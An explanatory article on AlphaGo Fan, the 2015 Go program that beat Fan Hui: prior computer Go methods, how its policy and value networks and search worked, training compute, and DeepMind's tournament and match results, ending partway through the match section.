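# AlphaGo Fan: the 2015 match against Fan Hui and the Nature paper

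## Computer Go before October 2015

AlphaGo Fan is the version of AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in London between 5 and 9 October 2015. DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company that Google owns, built the program and called it AlphaGo at the time, adding "Fan" later to distinguish this version from its successors. Fan Hui was a 2-dan professional who had won the European championship in 2013, 2014 and 2015. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full-sized board without a head start.

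DeepMind kept the result private for almost four months. *Nature* received the paper about the program, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* by Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), on 11 November 2015, accepted it on 5 January 2016 and published it on 27 January. The same day, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, announced the next match in *AlphaGo* (2016), a post on Google's blog. The program would play five games in Seoul in March against Lee Sedol of South Korea, whom Hassabis called the top player of the past decade.

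### The game and its grades

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move once placed, but a player can capture a connected group of the opponent's stones, and remove it from the board, by filling the last empty point next to it. The ko rule forbids a player to restore the position of the previous turn, since otherwise the two sides could capture and recapture the same stone forever. Each player aims to gain territory, the empty points that one side securely surrounds. When both players pass, they count the score. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White gets a bonus called komi, which was 7.5 points in the games against Fan Hui.

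Players of unequal strength can have a close game if the weaker one takes Black and places extra stones on the board before play begins. These handicap stones also define the amateur grades, as Gelly and colleagues (2012) explain in *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*. Beginners start at around 30 kyu and progress down to 1 kyu, then up through the dan grades. Each grade is worth one stone, so a 5 dan amateur should give a 2 dan amateur three stones. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 dan to 9 dan, and Fan Hui's rank of 2 dan professional was far above 2 dan amateur.

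The steps on the professional scale are also smaller. AI Impacts, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), notes that the top grades seem closer together than the lower ones. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, assumes that each step is about a third of a stone. On that assumption, a 2 dan and a 9 dan professional are a little over two stones apart, though 9 dan is the highest grade and its holders vary a good deal in strength.

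Researchers prefer to compare programs using Elo ratings, a scale that comes from chess. If two players' ratings differ by d points, the stronger is expected to win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their games. This is 79% for a gap of 230 points and about 93% for a gap of 460. Silver and colleagues treat 230 points as roughly one amateur dan on KGS, an online server where people and programs play each other for grades.

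### Why the methods of chess did not carry over

In principle, a computer could play Go perfectly by following every possible continuation to the end of the game and reasoning backwards from the results. With b legal moves per turn and a game of d turns, there are about b^d continuations. Silver and colleagues give b as about 35 and d as about 80 for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. This gives roughly 10^123 sequences for chess and 10^360 for Go. Some estimates put the length of a Go game at 300 moves or more, but at any plausible length there are too many sequences for a computer to search.

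Chess, at 10^123, is also too large to search exhaustively, yet IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so size alone cannot explain why Go was harder for computers. Instead of searching to the end of the game, chess programs look some moves ahead and score the position with an evaluation function, a formula that adds up the value of the pieces and adjusts for where they stand. A player who has lost a queen for nothing is almost certainly losing, and a simple formula can capture that.

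Nobody had found a formula of this kind for Go. All stones are alike, and *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) points out that their value depends on which ones will survive, and that this may stay undecided for a hundred moves. One side's better prospects elsewhere may offset the other's lead in territory, and a single extra stone can decide whether a large group lives. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the principles of good play were more qualitative in Go than in chess and depended more on judgement. Nearly fifty years later, Gelly and colleagues rated the best known evaluation formulas at beginner level.

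### Judging a position by random games

From about 2006, the strongest programs avoided this problem by judging positions with rollouts. In a rollout, the program plays a fast simulated game from the position to the end, choosing moves for both sides more or less at random, and records who won. A single rollout is almost useless, but thousands of them give a winning rate that can be compared with the rates for other positions. In an example from Schaeffer and colleagues, random play wins 73% of the time after move A and 54% after move B, so A looks better. The program needs no built-in measure of what makes a position good, only the rules and a way to count the score at the end.

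Purely random opponents miss obvious replies, though, so a move that works only against blunders can look strong. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) reduces this problem by using the results of earlier simulations. The program keeps a tree of positions, with the current one at the root, and repeats four steps many thousands of times. It descends the tree, picking a promising move for whichever side is to play, until it reaches a position at the edge. It plays a rollout from there, adds the win or loss to the record of every position it passed on the way down, and attaches one new position to the tree. As the records fill up, later simulations use better moves near the root and resemble real play more closely.

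The difficult part is the choice during the descent. A program that always follows the best record so far may abandon a good move after two unlucky rollouts, while one that tries everything equally wastes its time on bad moves. A common rule, UCT (upper confidence bounds on trees), scores a move as

W/N + C√(ln T / N)

where N is the number of simulations that have tried the move, W the number of those that won, T the number that have passed through the position and C a constant. The first term is the move's winning rate. The second is a bonus that is large for moves the search has hardly touched and shrinks as it tries them. The search therefore grows lopsided, deep along the good lines and shallow elsewhere. When time runs out, programs usually prefer a well-tested move to one with a slightly better percentage: 65,000 wins in 100,000 tries is a safer bet than 7 in 10.

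MCTS made Go programs much stronger. Before it, the best programs ranked about 6 kyu on KGS, according to Gelly and colleagues. By 2012 the Japanese program Zen ranked 4 dan there, in the top 5% of some 30,000 ranked players, and it reached 5 dan in faster games. Pachi, the strongest program with openly published code, ranked 2 dan. Programs also began to beat professionals with fewer and fewer handicap stones.

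| Year | Program | Professional opponent | Handicap stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan, 8 dan | 9 |
| 2008 | Crazy Stone | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 8, then 7 |
| 2009 | MoGo | Zhou Junxun, 9 dan | 7 |
| 2010 | Zen | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 6 |
| 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki, 9 dan | 5, then 4 |
| 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan | 4 |

The table lists selected wins. The programs also lost games, so it shows what they could achieve at their best rather than their usual level. On the small 9-by-9 board, programs had beaten professionals without a handicap, as Fuego did against Zhou Junxun in 2009. On the full board, they were still too weak to play professionals on even terms. In 2014 Crazy Stone played a five-game match without a handicap against Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a strong German amateur (6 dan). It won the first game by 1.5 points but lost the match.

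### Networks that predict expert moves

Some of the progress after 2006 came from adding some knowledge of Go back into the programs. Rémi Coulom, the French programmer of Crazy Stone, had his program learn from game records which small patterns of stones experts tend to play, and used the result to guide both the tree search and the rollouts. Crazy Stone could then predict the expert's next move in about 35% of positions. In late 2014 two groups independently replaced the patterns with deep convolutional neural networks, many-layered networks that had recently transformed image recognition. They gave the network the board as a 19-by-19 image and trained it to predict where the human had played.

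Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, trained an eight-layer network at the University of Edinburgh. It predicted 41.1% of moves in a collection of professional games and 44.4% in games by strong players on KGS. They noted that a network could predict moves well and still play badly, because one that finds the expert move half the time and blunders otherwise will lose. To test its play, they had it always choose its most probable move, without looking ahead. It won between 85% and 91% of its games against GNU Go, an older program without MCTS, but only 12% to 14% against Fuego. They estimated its level at 4 to 5 kyu and said the obvious next step was to use such a network to guide MCTS.

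The other group included four people who later co-wrote the AlphaGo paper. Their paper, *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2015), first posted in December 2014, described a twelve-layer network trained on about 27 million positions from KGS. The network predicted 55% of expert moves. Huang, an amateur 6 dan, predicted 52% on a sample of the same positions, with a wide margin of error. The expert's move was among the network's ten highest-ranked moves 94% of the time. This matters for search because a program that can safely ignore all but ten moves has a far smaller tree to explore.

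Without any search, this network won 97% of its games against GNU Go and was roughly even with Pachi at 10,000 rollouts per move. With 100,000 rollouts, Pachi won 89% of the games. Depth made a large difference. A small three-layer version predicted 37.5% of moves and beat GNU Go in only 3% of games. Maddison and colleagues also combined the network with search, as the Edinburgh pair had proposed. The network was too slow to process every position in the tree, so the search continued without waiting for its predictions, which arrived in batches. The combined program still beat the network alone in 87% of games.

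DeepMind's January 2016 account of this history was a little generous to AlphaGo. In *AlphaGo*, a post on Google's research blog, Silver and Hassabis (2016) compared the program's 57% accuracy at predicting moves with a "previous record" of 44%, the Edinburgh figure. But DeepMind's own researchers had published 55% a year earlier. The Nature paper is more careful and limits the comparison to other research groups.

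*Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) describes Facebook's competing project, a network called Darkforest. Improved versions were trained to predict the next three moves instead of one. The best version predicted the next move correctly only about two percentage points more often than DeepMind's 2014 network, but it won 73% of its games against Pachi with 100,000 rollouts, compared with 11% for DeepMind's network. A small difference in accuracy could evidently accompany a large difference in strength, perhaps because a few critical moves decide a game. The first Darkforest began playing on KGS on 31 August 2015, and KGS later ranked it at about 1 kyu to 1 dan. The versions that reached 3 dan without search and 5 dan with search came out after Fan Hui had lost his match.

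### "A decade away"

Silver and colleagues wrote that people had believed a win over a professional was at least a decade away, and cited three works in support. Two are surveys of computer game-playing, by Jonathan Schaeffer in 2000 and Martin Müller in 2002, which are too old to show what people expected in 2015. The third is a 2014 Wired article by Alan Levinovitz, who asked Coulom when a machine would beat a professional without a handicap. Coulom's program Crazy Stone had just beaten a leading professional with four handicap stones. He guessed maybe ten years, and said he did not like to make predictions.

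His guess was in line with other forecasts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that programs had been gaining about one dan a year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. On the day of the announcement, Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI, said in the institute's *Are humans dethroned in Go* (2016) that many experts had not expected AI to crack Go in the next ten years.

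According to a post on the forum LessWrong, *June 2012*, a moderator at a celebration of Alan Turing's centenary asked a hall full of eminent computer scientists when computers would beat people at Go, and only one person raised a hand for less than ten years. This often-told story is weaker evidence of expert opinion than it looks, partly because Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, had just warned the audience against optimism. Readers who watched the recording added that the question was muddled. Some people seem to have understood "10 years" as "about ten years", and many never raised a hand. Most of those present were also not specialists in Go programs.

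Some people who knew game programs well expected a shorter wait. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, predicted in 2007 that a world-champion-level Go machine was possible within ten years, though he thought brute-force search would achieve it. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extrapolated from the trend of the preceding years and predicted 2015. Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, said at a conference in 2015 that it would take five years at most.

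The trend could be read either way. Zen was ranked 5 dan on KGS in 2012, and if the best humans were fewer than five stones stronger, a gain of one stone a year would have closed the gap by about 2017. A LessWrong commenter made this calculation, but only in hindsight. Progress had also slowed, as Schaeffer and colleagues noted in 2014, and the handicap in the best wins over professionals had stayed at four stones since 2012. Ten years was a reasonable guess for how long programs of Crazy Stone's type would need to catch up with the best humans.

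The forecasts also concerned different feats. Bostrom meant beating the world champion, Coulom meant beating players like the one Crazy Stone had just faced, and Silver and Hassabis meant beating the world's "elite group" of professionals. Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, was not in that group. The Nature paper's version of the forecast required only beating a professional, and his defeat came about nine years before the date it gave. Whether the forecasts about the best players had also failed depended on how much stronger the program was than Fan Hui.

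## How AlphaGo was trained and how it chose moves

By 2015 programmers had a good search method for Go and networks that could predict expert moves, but no better way to judge a position than rollouts. AlphaGo Fan combined tree search with two kinds of neural network. A policy network gives each legal move a probability of being played, so the search can concentrate on a few moves. A value network predicts from a position who will win, so the search can judge a line of play without following it to the end. DeepMind trained these networks in three stages, first on human games and then on self-play (games a program plays against itself or its earlier versions).

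### Predicting human moves

The first stage used supervised learning (SL), which means training on examples with known answers, to produce the SL policy network. The examples were 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS by players ranked 6 to 9 dan, each paired with the move the human chose. Silver and colleagues held back a million positions for testing and trained the network on the rest in all eight rotations and reflections of the board, since these do not change which move is good.

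The network received each position as 48 planes, each a 19-by-19 grid of numbers. Three planes marked the player's stones, the opponent's stones and the empty points. Others recorded how recently each stone was played and how many liberties (adjacent empty points) each group had. The position then passed through 13 layers. Each of the first twelve slid a set of small filters across the board, and each filter responded to a local pattern in the output of the layer below. The filters covered 5 by 5 points in the first layer and 3 by 3 in the others, so the area that could influence a point grew with each layer and by the twelfth included stones 13 points away. The last layer gave every legal move a probability.

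Training adjusted the network's weights, written σ, according to the rule

Δσ ∝ ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂σ

where s is the position, a the human's move and p(a|s) the probability the network gave that move. The derivative is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises log p(a|s) fastest. Each step therefore made the human's move slightly more probable and the alternatives less so. DeepMind ran 340 million steps of 16 positions each, which took about three weeks on 50 GPUs, the graphics chips that do most of the arithmetic in neural networks.

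The 57.0% accuracy that DeepMind announced came from a larger network than the one that played Fan Hui. It had 256 filters per layer instead of 192, and DeepMind averaged its predictions over all eight orientations of the board. The table compares these two networks with a third version. The last two columns give each network's share of wins against the match network, first when both picked moves on their own and then when both guided AlphaGo's search.

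| Filters | Orientations averaged | Accuracy | Time per position | Wins without search | Wins with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 (match network) | 1 | 55.4% | 4.8 ms | 50% | 50% |
| 256 | 1 | 55.9% | 7.1 ms | 67% | 55% |
| 256 | 8 | 57.0% | 55.3 ms | 69% | 5% |

The most accurate network played best on its own but was by far the worst in a search, because it took more than eleven times as long to process each position. The match network predicted 55.4% of human moves correctly, almost the same as the 55% that DeepMind's researchers had reported in 2014, so AlphaGo's advance did not come from better prediction.

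DeepMind also trained a much cruder predictor for the rollouts. This rollout policy used only small patterns of stones around a candidate move and around the opponent's last move. It predicted 24.2% of expert moves and took 2 microseconds to choose a move. With it, one processor thread could simulate about 1,000 complete games a second.

### Playing to win

A network that imitates strong amateurs also learns their mistakes, and it gets no credit for a better move that the human missed. In the second stage DeepMind therefore trained a copy of the SL policy network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to the results. The outcome was the RL policy network. It had the same structure and started from the same weights, now written ρ. It played games against earlier versions of itself, and after each game DeepMind updated the weights by

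Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

for every move a that the network had made. The only new term is z, which is +1 if the network won the game and −1 if it lost. A win made all the moves in the game more probable, and a loss made them all less probable. The rule, called REINFORCE, dates from 1992. It is crude, since it also rewards the blunders in a won game, but blunders turn up more often in lost games and over many games the errors largely cancel.

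The network played 1.28 million games, in 10,000 batches of 128, in one day on 50 GPUs. DeepMind picked the opponent for each batch at random from a pool of the network's past versions, and added the current version to the pool every 500 batches. If the network had always played against its latest version, it might have learned tricks that worked only against that version.

The RL policy network won more than 80% of its games against the SL policy network, a gain of about one amateur dan by Silver and colleagues' conversion. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi at 100,000 simulations per move. The Nature paper compares this with the 11% that DeepMind's 2014 network scored against Pachi. That comparison overstates the effect of reinforcement learning, because AlphaGo's SL policy network was already much stronger than the 2014 network. In DeepMind's tournament, the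 SL policy network won about 55% of its games against Pachi at 400,000 simulations, also without search. Dean's (2026) post *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* mistakenly attributes the 11% to AlphaGo's SL policy network instead of the 2014 network.

### Judging a position

The third stage trained the value network. Its layers resemble those of the policy networks, but they end in a single number between −1, a certain loss for the player to move, and +1, a certain win. Ideally this number would be the result under perfect play, which nobody can compute. DeepMind settled for the average result when the RL policy network plays both sides from that position. With θ for the weights and v(s) for the prediction, the rule was

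Δθ ∝ (z − v(s)) · ∂v(s) / ∂θ

so each step moved the prediction towards the actual result z, and moved it further when the error was larger.

DeepMind first trained the value network to predict results from positions in the KGS games, but it did poorly on positions it had not been trained on. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so extra positions from the same game added little information, and the network could memorise the result of each game without learning what made a position good.

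To remedy this, DeepMind generated 30 million separate games by self-play and took one position from each. For each game, the program picked a move number at random, up to 450. The SL policy network played both sides until that move, the program chose that move entirely at random from the legal ones, and the RL policy network played the rest. The data included only the position just after the random move and the game's final result. The random move and the less predictable SL network made the positions more varied, while the stronger RL network made the result a fair measure of the position. After a week's training on 50 GPUs, the error was almost as low on new positions (0.234) as on the training positions (0.226).

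Silver and colleagues then compared the value network with rollouts on positions from expert games. One pass through the network predicted the winner more accurately than the average of 100 fast rollouts. It was nearly as accurate as rollouts in which the RL policy network chose every move, and used 15,000 times less computation. All the training games had a komi of 7.5, so the network was suited only to games with that komi.

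### One simulation

AlphaGo's search used the four steps of MCTS, but the networks changed how it chose moves and judged positions. For each move in the tree, it stored three numbers: P, the probability from the SL policy network; N, the number of simulations that had included the move; and Q, their average result on the scale from −1 to +1.

In the first step, selection, the program follows the move with the highest Q + u at each position, where

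u = c · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

and ΣN is the number of simulations that have tried any move in that position. The constant c was 5. Like the bonus in UCT, u shrinks as the search tries a move more often. The difference is the factor P, which gives a large bonus to moves that a strong human would probably play and almost none to the rest. As the simulations accumulate, Q counts for more and P for less.

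Suppose the search has tried only two moves in a position, A 60 times and B 4 times. Then √(ΣN) is √64, or 8.

| Move | P | N | Q | u | Q + u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The policy network gives move A five times the probability of move B, but the search has already examined A thoroughly and B's few results are better, so the program follows B.

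In the next step, expansion, AlphaGo added a position to the tree only after about 40 visits, because the slow policy network had to compute the values of P for each new position.

In the third step, evaluation, the program judges the position at the edge in two ways. The value network gives its estimate v, and a rollout gives a result z of +1 or −1. The program combines them as

V = (1 − λ)v + λz

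with λ = 0.5, so that both count equally. If the value network gives 0.3 after move B, from the point of view of the player choosing between A and B, and that player loses the rollout, then V = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.35.

The last step, backup, updates the records along the path. The search has now tried B 5 times, and B's Q falls from 0.20 to (4 × 0.20 − 0.35)/5 = 0.09. Its bonus falls too, and its total drops to about 0.76. That is still higher than A's total, so the next simulation follows B again. If each visit to B returned −0.35, the search would go back to A after four such visits.

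Combining the value network's estimate with rollout results made sense because the two have different weaknesses. The network approximates the outcome of strong play but can be wrong about a fight that depends on an exact sequence of moves, while a rollout counts a real final score but reaches it through weak play. The program was weaker when it used only one of them.

P came from the SL policy network. The RL policy network played better on its own, but when DeepMind tried both in the search, the SL network worked better. Silver and colleagues presume this is because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one, but they report no experiment that isolates the cause. Their explanation fits the formula for u, since a network that puts nearly all its probability on one move leaves almost no bonus for the others, and the search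 would seldom discover that the network was wrong. The RL policy network was still useful for training the value network, which worked better when based on the RL network's games than on the SL network's.

### From simulations to a move

When the time for a search ran out, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often, as earlier programs usually did. If a different move had the highest average evaluation, it searched for longer before choosing. It kept the relevant part of the search tree for its next turn, continued searching during the opponent's turn, and spent most of its time on the middle of the game. It resigned when it estimated that its chance of winning was below 10%.

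The networks were thousands of times slower than the rollout policy, so the search continued while they ran. CPUs handled the tree search and the rollouts, while GPUs evaluated positions in parallel and returned results as they finished. Until the policy network's probabilities arrived, the search used rough ones from a larger pattern-based predictor. Forty search threads ran at once. To keep them from all following the same line, the program temporarily recorded three losses against any move that a thread was exploring. It also presented each position to the networks in one of its eight orientations, chosen at random, which gave much of the benefit of averaging over all eight without the extra computation.

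The single-machine version used 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. The distributed version, which played Fan Hui, used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. It kept the search tree on one master machine and sent the rest of the work to others. The extra hardware made it stronger, but it still examined thousands of times fewer positions in the match than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

### Go knowledge and borrowed methods

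Silver and colleagues also note that Deep Blue relied on a handwritten evaluation function, whereas AlphaGo's networks learned "purely through general-purpose supervised and reinforcement learning methods". That describes the training fairly, but people had put some knowledge of Go into the inputs. Two of the 48 planes marked moves that would win or escape a ladder, a chase in which one side keeps threatening capture and the other keeps extending. A small program worked out the ladders for the network. Another plane marked moves that were legal and did not fill the player's own eyes, the enclosed points that keep a group alive.

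The rollout policy contained more hand-built knowledge. Silver and colleagues list its features, which included 69,338 patterns of 3 by 3 points around a move, 32,207 diamond-shaped patterns around the previous move, and 8,192 patterns for nakade, a move inside an enclosed space that stops a group from making two eyes. People decided which kinds of pattern to include, and DeepMind learned each pattern's weight from 8 million positions played on Tygem, another Go server. But AlphaGo had no opening book, and its rollouts used less hand-built knowledge than those of the best earlier programs.

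The hand-built inputs to the policy network made only a modest difference. When DeepMind kept just the 20 planes for the stones, their age and their liberties, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 54.7%, and AlphaGo with that network won 40% of its games against the match network. When DeepMind also removed the age and liberties, accuracy fell to 47.6% and the win rate to 15%. Most of the lost accuracy came from removing the stones' age, a record of recent moves that takes no expertise to provide.

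The methods were not new either. Dean calls AlphaGo's components "fairly standard pieces", most of them familiar to students in her course, and attributes its success to combining them on a very large scale with careful engineering. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, also describes its techniques as the result of many years of research. Both are right about the algorithms but understate the advance in the value network. Earlier programs that used neural networks to judge Go positions had played at a weak kyu level on small boards. DeepMind was the first to make the idea work well on the full board, and changing the training data to include only one position from each game did much to make that possible.

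### The cost of training

The reported training used 50 GPUs for about three weeks, then a day, then a week, for a total of about 1,450 GPU-days. This excludes generating the 30 million self-play games, which could have taken nearly as much computation again. The RL policy network played 1.28 million games in its one day of training, and at that pace 30 million would take more than three weeks, or about 1,200 GPU-days. The true figure may be lower, because part of that day went into updating the weights. DeepMind also repeated the stages, using the value network's predictions to reduce the noise in the reinforcement learning, and reported a small gain in strength. The total excludes that repetition and any failed experiments.

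Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI systems, estimates that training AlphaGo Fan took 3.8 × 10^20 arithmetic operations. Over 1,450 GPU-days, that would be about 3 trillion operations a second for each GPU, a plausible rate for 2015 hardware. The total was large for the time, roughly 800 times Epoch AI's figure for AlexNet, the network that set off the boom in image recognition in 2012. Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 1.3 million times as many as AlphaGo Fan. These estimates are rough. Epoch AI's guide to its methods, *Estimation*, gives error ranges from a factor of 3 for the most confident figures to a factor of 31 for speculative ones, but even the widest range leaves an enormous gap between AlphaGo Fan and Grok 4.

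Training a strong Go program has also become cheaper. Eric Jang, an AI researcher who spent part of a sabbatical rebuilding AlphaGo, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Eric Jang*) that the open-source program KataGo had cut the computation needed to train one from scratch by a factor of 40. He thought that work that once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars could now be done with a few thousand dollars of rented computing.

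### Whether it needed human games

Human games gave AlphaGo Fan's RL policy network its starting point, and they directed the search in every game through the SL policy network. In 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which began with random play and learned only from self-play. It beat AlphaGo Lee, the improved version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol in March 2016, by 100 games to 0. A program could therefore reach a higher level than AlphaGo Fan's without training on human games. By Epoch AI's estimates, AlphaGo Zero's training used only about 1.7 times as many operations as AlphaGo Fan's and a third as many as AlphaGo Lee's.

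AlphaGo Zero later learned without human games, but it also used a different training method, so its success doesn't show that DeepMind could have left them out in 2015. AlphaGo Fan's reinforcement learning used no search and judged moves only by the result of the whole game. AlphaGo Zero also searched during training. A search usually finds a better move than the network's first choice, so the network could learn from a correction at every turn instead of only from the final result. With the older method, a network that started from random play would have had much less to learn from.

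The human games may even have limited AlphaGo in places. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), David Silver, who led the work on both programs, recalls that AlphaGo Zero discovered joseki, the standard opening sequences that people have refined over centuries. As training continued, it replaced some of them with its own sequences, which no human player knew.

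## Tests against other programs and the match with Fan Hui

DeepMind tested the finished program in a tournament against other Go programs and in a match against a professional, Fan Hui. The tournament produced hundreds of games against programs that were all much weaker than AlphaGo, while Fan Hui, a far stronger opponent, played only ten games.

### The tournament

AlphaGo's opponents were the two strongest commercial programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, the two strongest open-source programs, Pachi and Fuego, and the older GNU Go. Each program had up to 5 seconds per move, and the games used Chinese rules and a komi of 7.5. Silver and colleagues ran the latest version of each program on the best hardware it supported. AlphaGo's hardware included eight GPUs, while the other programs used none. Because the tournament compared complete systems, its results don't separate the effect of AlphaGo's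 methods from that of its extra computing power.

Single-machine AlphaGo won 494 of its 495 games. Its win rates against each opponent imply that the one loss was to Zen. The last two columns of the table give its win percentages in even games and in games where the opponent had four handicap stones.

| Program | CPUs | Best KGS rank | Elo | AlphaGo's wins, even | AlphaGo's wins, four stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
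| AlphaGo, distributed | 1,202 | – | 3,140 | – | – |
| AlphaGo, single machine | 48 | – | 2,890 | – | – |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 6 dan | 1,929 | 100% | 77% |
| Zen | 8 | 6 dan | 1,888 | 99% | 86% |
| Pachi | 16 | 2 dan | 1,298 | 100% | 99% |
| Fuego | 16 | – | 1,148 | 100% | – |
| GNU Go | 1 | 5 kyu | 431 | 100% | – |

A score of 494 out of 495 shows that AlphaGo was far ahead but gives little idea how far, since a much stronger program would have scored about the same. The handicap games are a better measure. White normally gives up the komi in such games, but DeepMind kept it at 7.5 to suit the value network. Silver and colleagues reckoned that this made four stones worth three free moves to Black instead of the usual three and a half. AlphaGo won 77% of these games against Crazy Stone, which corresponds to 210 Elo points, or nearly one amateur dan. Adding about one dan for each free move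 makes AlphaGo about four dan stronger than Crazy Stone. Their rating difference of 961 points gives almost the same figure.

Four of the five opponents used MCTS and evaluated positions with rollouts. AlphaGo also used MCTS and relied partly on rollouts, so these games were unlikely to expose any weakness it shared with those programs.

### The contribution of each part

DeepMind also entered versions of AlphaGo with parts removed. All of them ran on the same machine, so a version with only one network could use all eight GPUs for that network. The versions without a policy network took their move probabilities from the cruder, pattern-based predictor. The policy network on its own played without search.

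| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo | Wins against Crazy Stone with four stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 | 77% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 | 53% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 | 12% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 | 15% |
| No | Yes | No | 1,655 | 0% |
| Yes | No | No | 1,517 | 0% |
| No | No | Yes | 1,457 | 0% |

Removing the policy network lowered AlphaGo's rating by 813 points, removing the rollouts lowered it by 713, and removing the value network lowered it by 474. The policy network, which was similar to one DeepMind's researchers had published in 2014, therefore mattered most, and the value network, the main novelty, mattered least. Even without rollouts, AlphaGo beat Crazy Stone, which relied on them, in 74% of even games.

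Ratings can exaggerate such differences when closely related programs play each other. Petr Baudiš, who co-wrote Pachi, wrote in the forum thread *DeepMind give AlphaGo strength graph, and it will shock you!* that an improved program may win 75% of its games against its older version but only 52% against an unrelated program. This is probably because the old and new versions judge most positions alike, so a small improvement can decide many of the games between them.

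The tournament results show signs of the same effect. The full program won 95% of its games against the version without the value network, which corresponds to a lead of about 510 points. When opponents received four handicap stones, adding the value network raised AlphaGo's win rate from 53% to 77% against Crazy Stone and from 67% to 86% against Zen. Each gain is only about 190 points. The handicap games may understate the value network's contribution, since it had trained on games without a handicap, but the difference between 510 and 190 points is large.

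Gains in self-play sometimes carry over fully to games against people. Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's main programmers, replied to Baudiš that Crazy Stone and Zen had since added policy networks. He put the improvement in self-play at 80% or more and said that both programs had risen by one grade on KGS, to 7 dan. If he meant the share of games won, 80% corresponds to about 240 points, or one grade, so the programs gained as much against people as against their older versions. Huang still agreed that self-play results called for caution. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, also took this into account. It included AlphaGo's matches against people in its ratings because otherwise the figures would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

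Elo ratings also assume that strength is transitive, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will usually beat C. They cannot represent a cycle in which C usually beats A. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, examined a possible cycle of this kind in AlphaGo's tournament. The version with only a value network won 70% of its games against the policy network alone. The policy network won all its games against Zen, but Zen won 60% of its games against the value-network version.

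This circular pattern of results may be an accident, though. Silver and colleagues' confidence intervals imply that the policy network played Zen only about nine times, and the interval for Zen against the value-network version includes 50%. The policy network also won just 8% of its games against Crazy Stone, a program about as strong as Zen. Its perfect score against Zen may therefore come from a fault in those games or an error in the published table.

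### More computing power during play

In another set of games, DeepMind varied the hardware and gave each version 2 seconds per move.

| GPUs | CPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 |
| 112 | 764 | 3,079 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 |

Adding a second GPU raised AlphaGo's rating by 557 points, more than all the later increases together. Going from eight GPUs to 176, with 25 times as many CPUs, added 250. The largest version won 53% of its games against the one with 176 GPUs, which is too close to half to show that it was stronger. With eight GPUs, increasing the number of search threads from one to 40 also raised the rating, from 2,203 to 2,890. Some distributed versions ran more or fewer than 40 threads, so the table does not isolate the effect of the processors.

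AlphaGo's lead over other programs evidently did not depend on a huge computer, since with two GPUs it rated about 800 points above Crazy Stone. The benefit of the distributed version is less certain. It won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, but both were versions of the same program. It also won every game against other programs, but the single-machine version had won nearly all of its games against them, so these results don't show how much stronger the distributed version was. DeepMind did not test the distributed version with handicaps, and the match with Fan Hui was its only published test against an opponent of similar strength.

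### The match

Fan Hui came from China, became a professional in 1996 and moved to France in 2000. Despite his European titles, he ranked well below the best players in Asia. The Telegraph, quoted in the forum thread *Fan Hui*, reported that he rose from about 600th in the world to 300th over three months in early 2016. Rémi Coulom, the programmer of Crazy Stone, runs the site Go Ratings, which lists eight of Fan's games between 12 December 2013 and 12 December 2014. Fan won one of them. His opponents included Park Junghwan of South Korea, whose rating was more than 600 points higher, a gap at which the weaker player wins about 3% of games.

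Toby Manning, treasurer of the British Go Association, refereed the match and describes the arrangements in the British Go Journal's *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* (2016). He took no fee, to remain independent, and DeepMind agreed to sponsor the London Open tournament instead. Fan played on an ordinary board. Huang placed AlphaGo's stones and entered Fan's moves into the computer, while another DeepMind employee pressed the clock. In the British Go Association's *Major Step Forward in Artificial Intelligence*, Manning said that the games took place under full tournament conditions and that playing a machine put Fan at no disadvantage.

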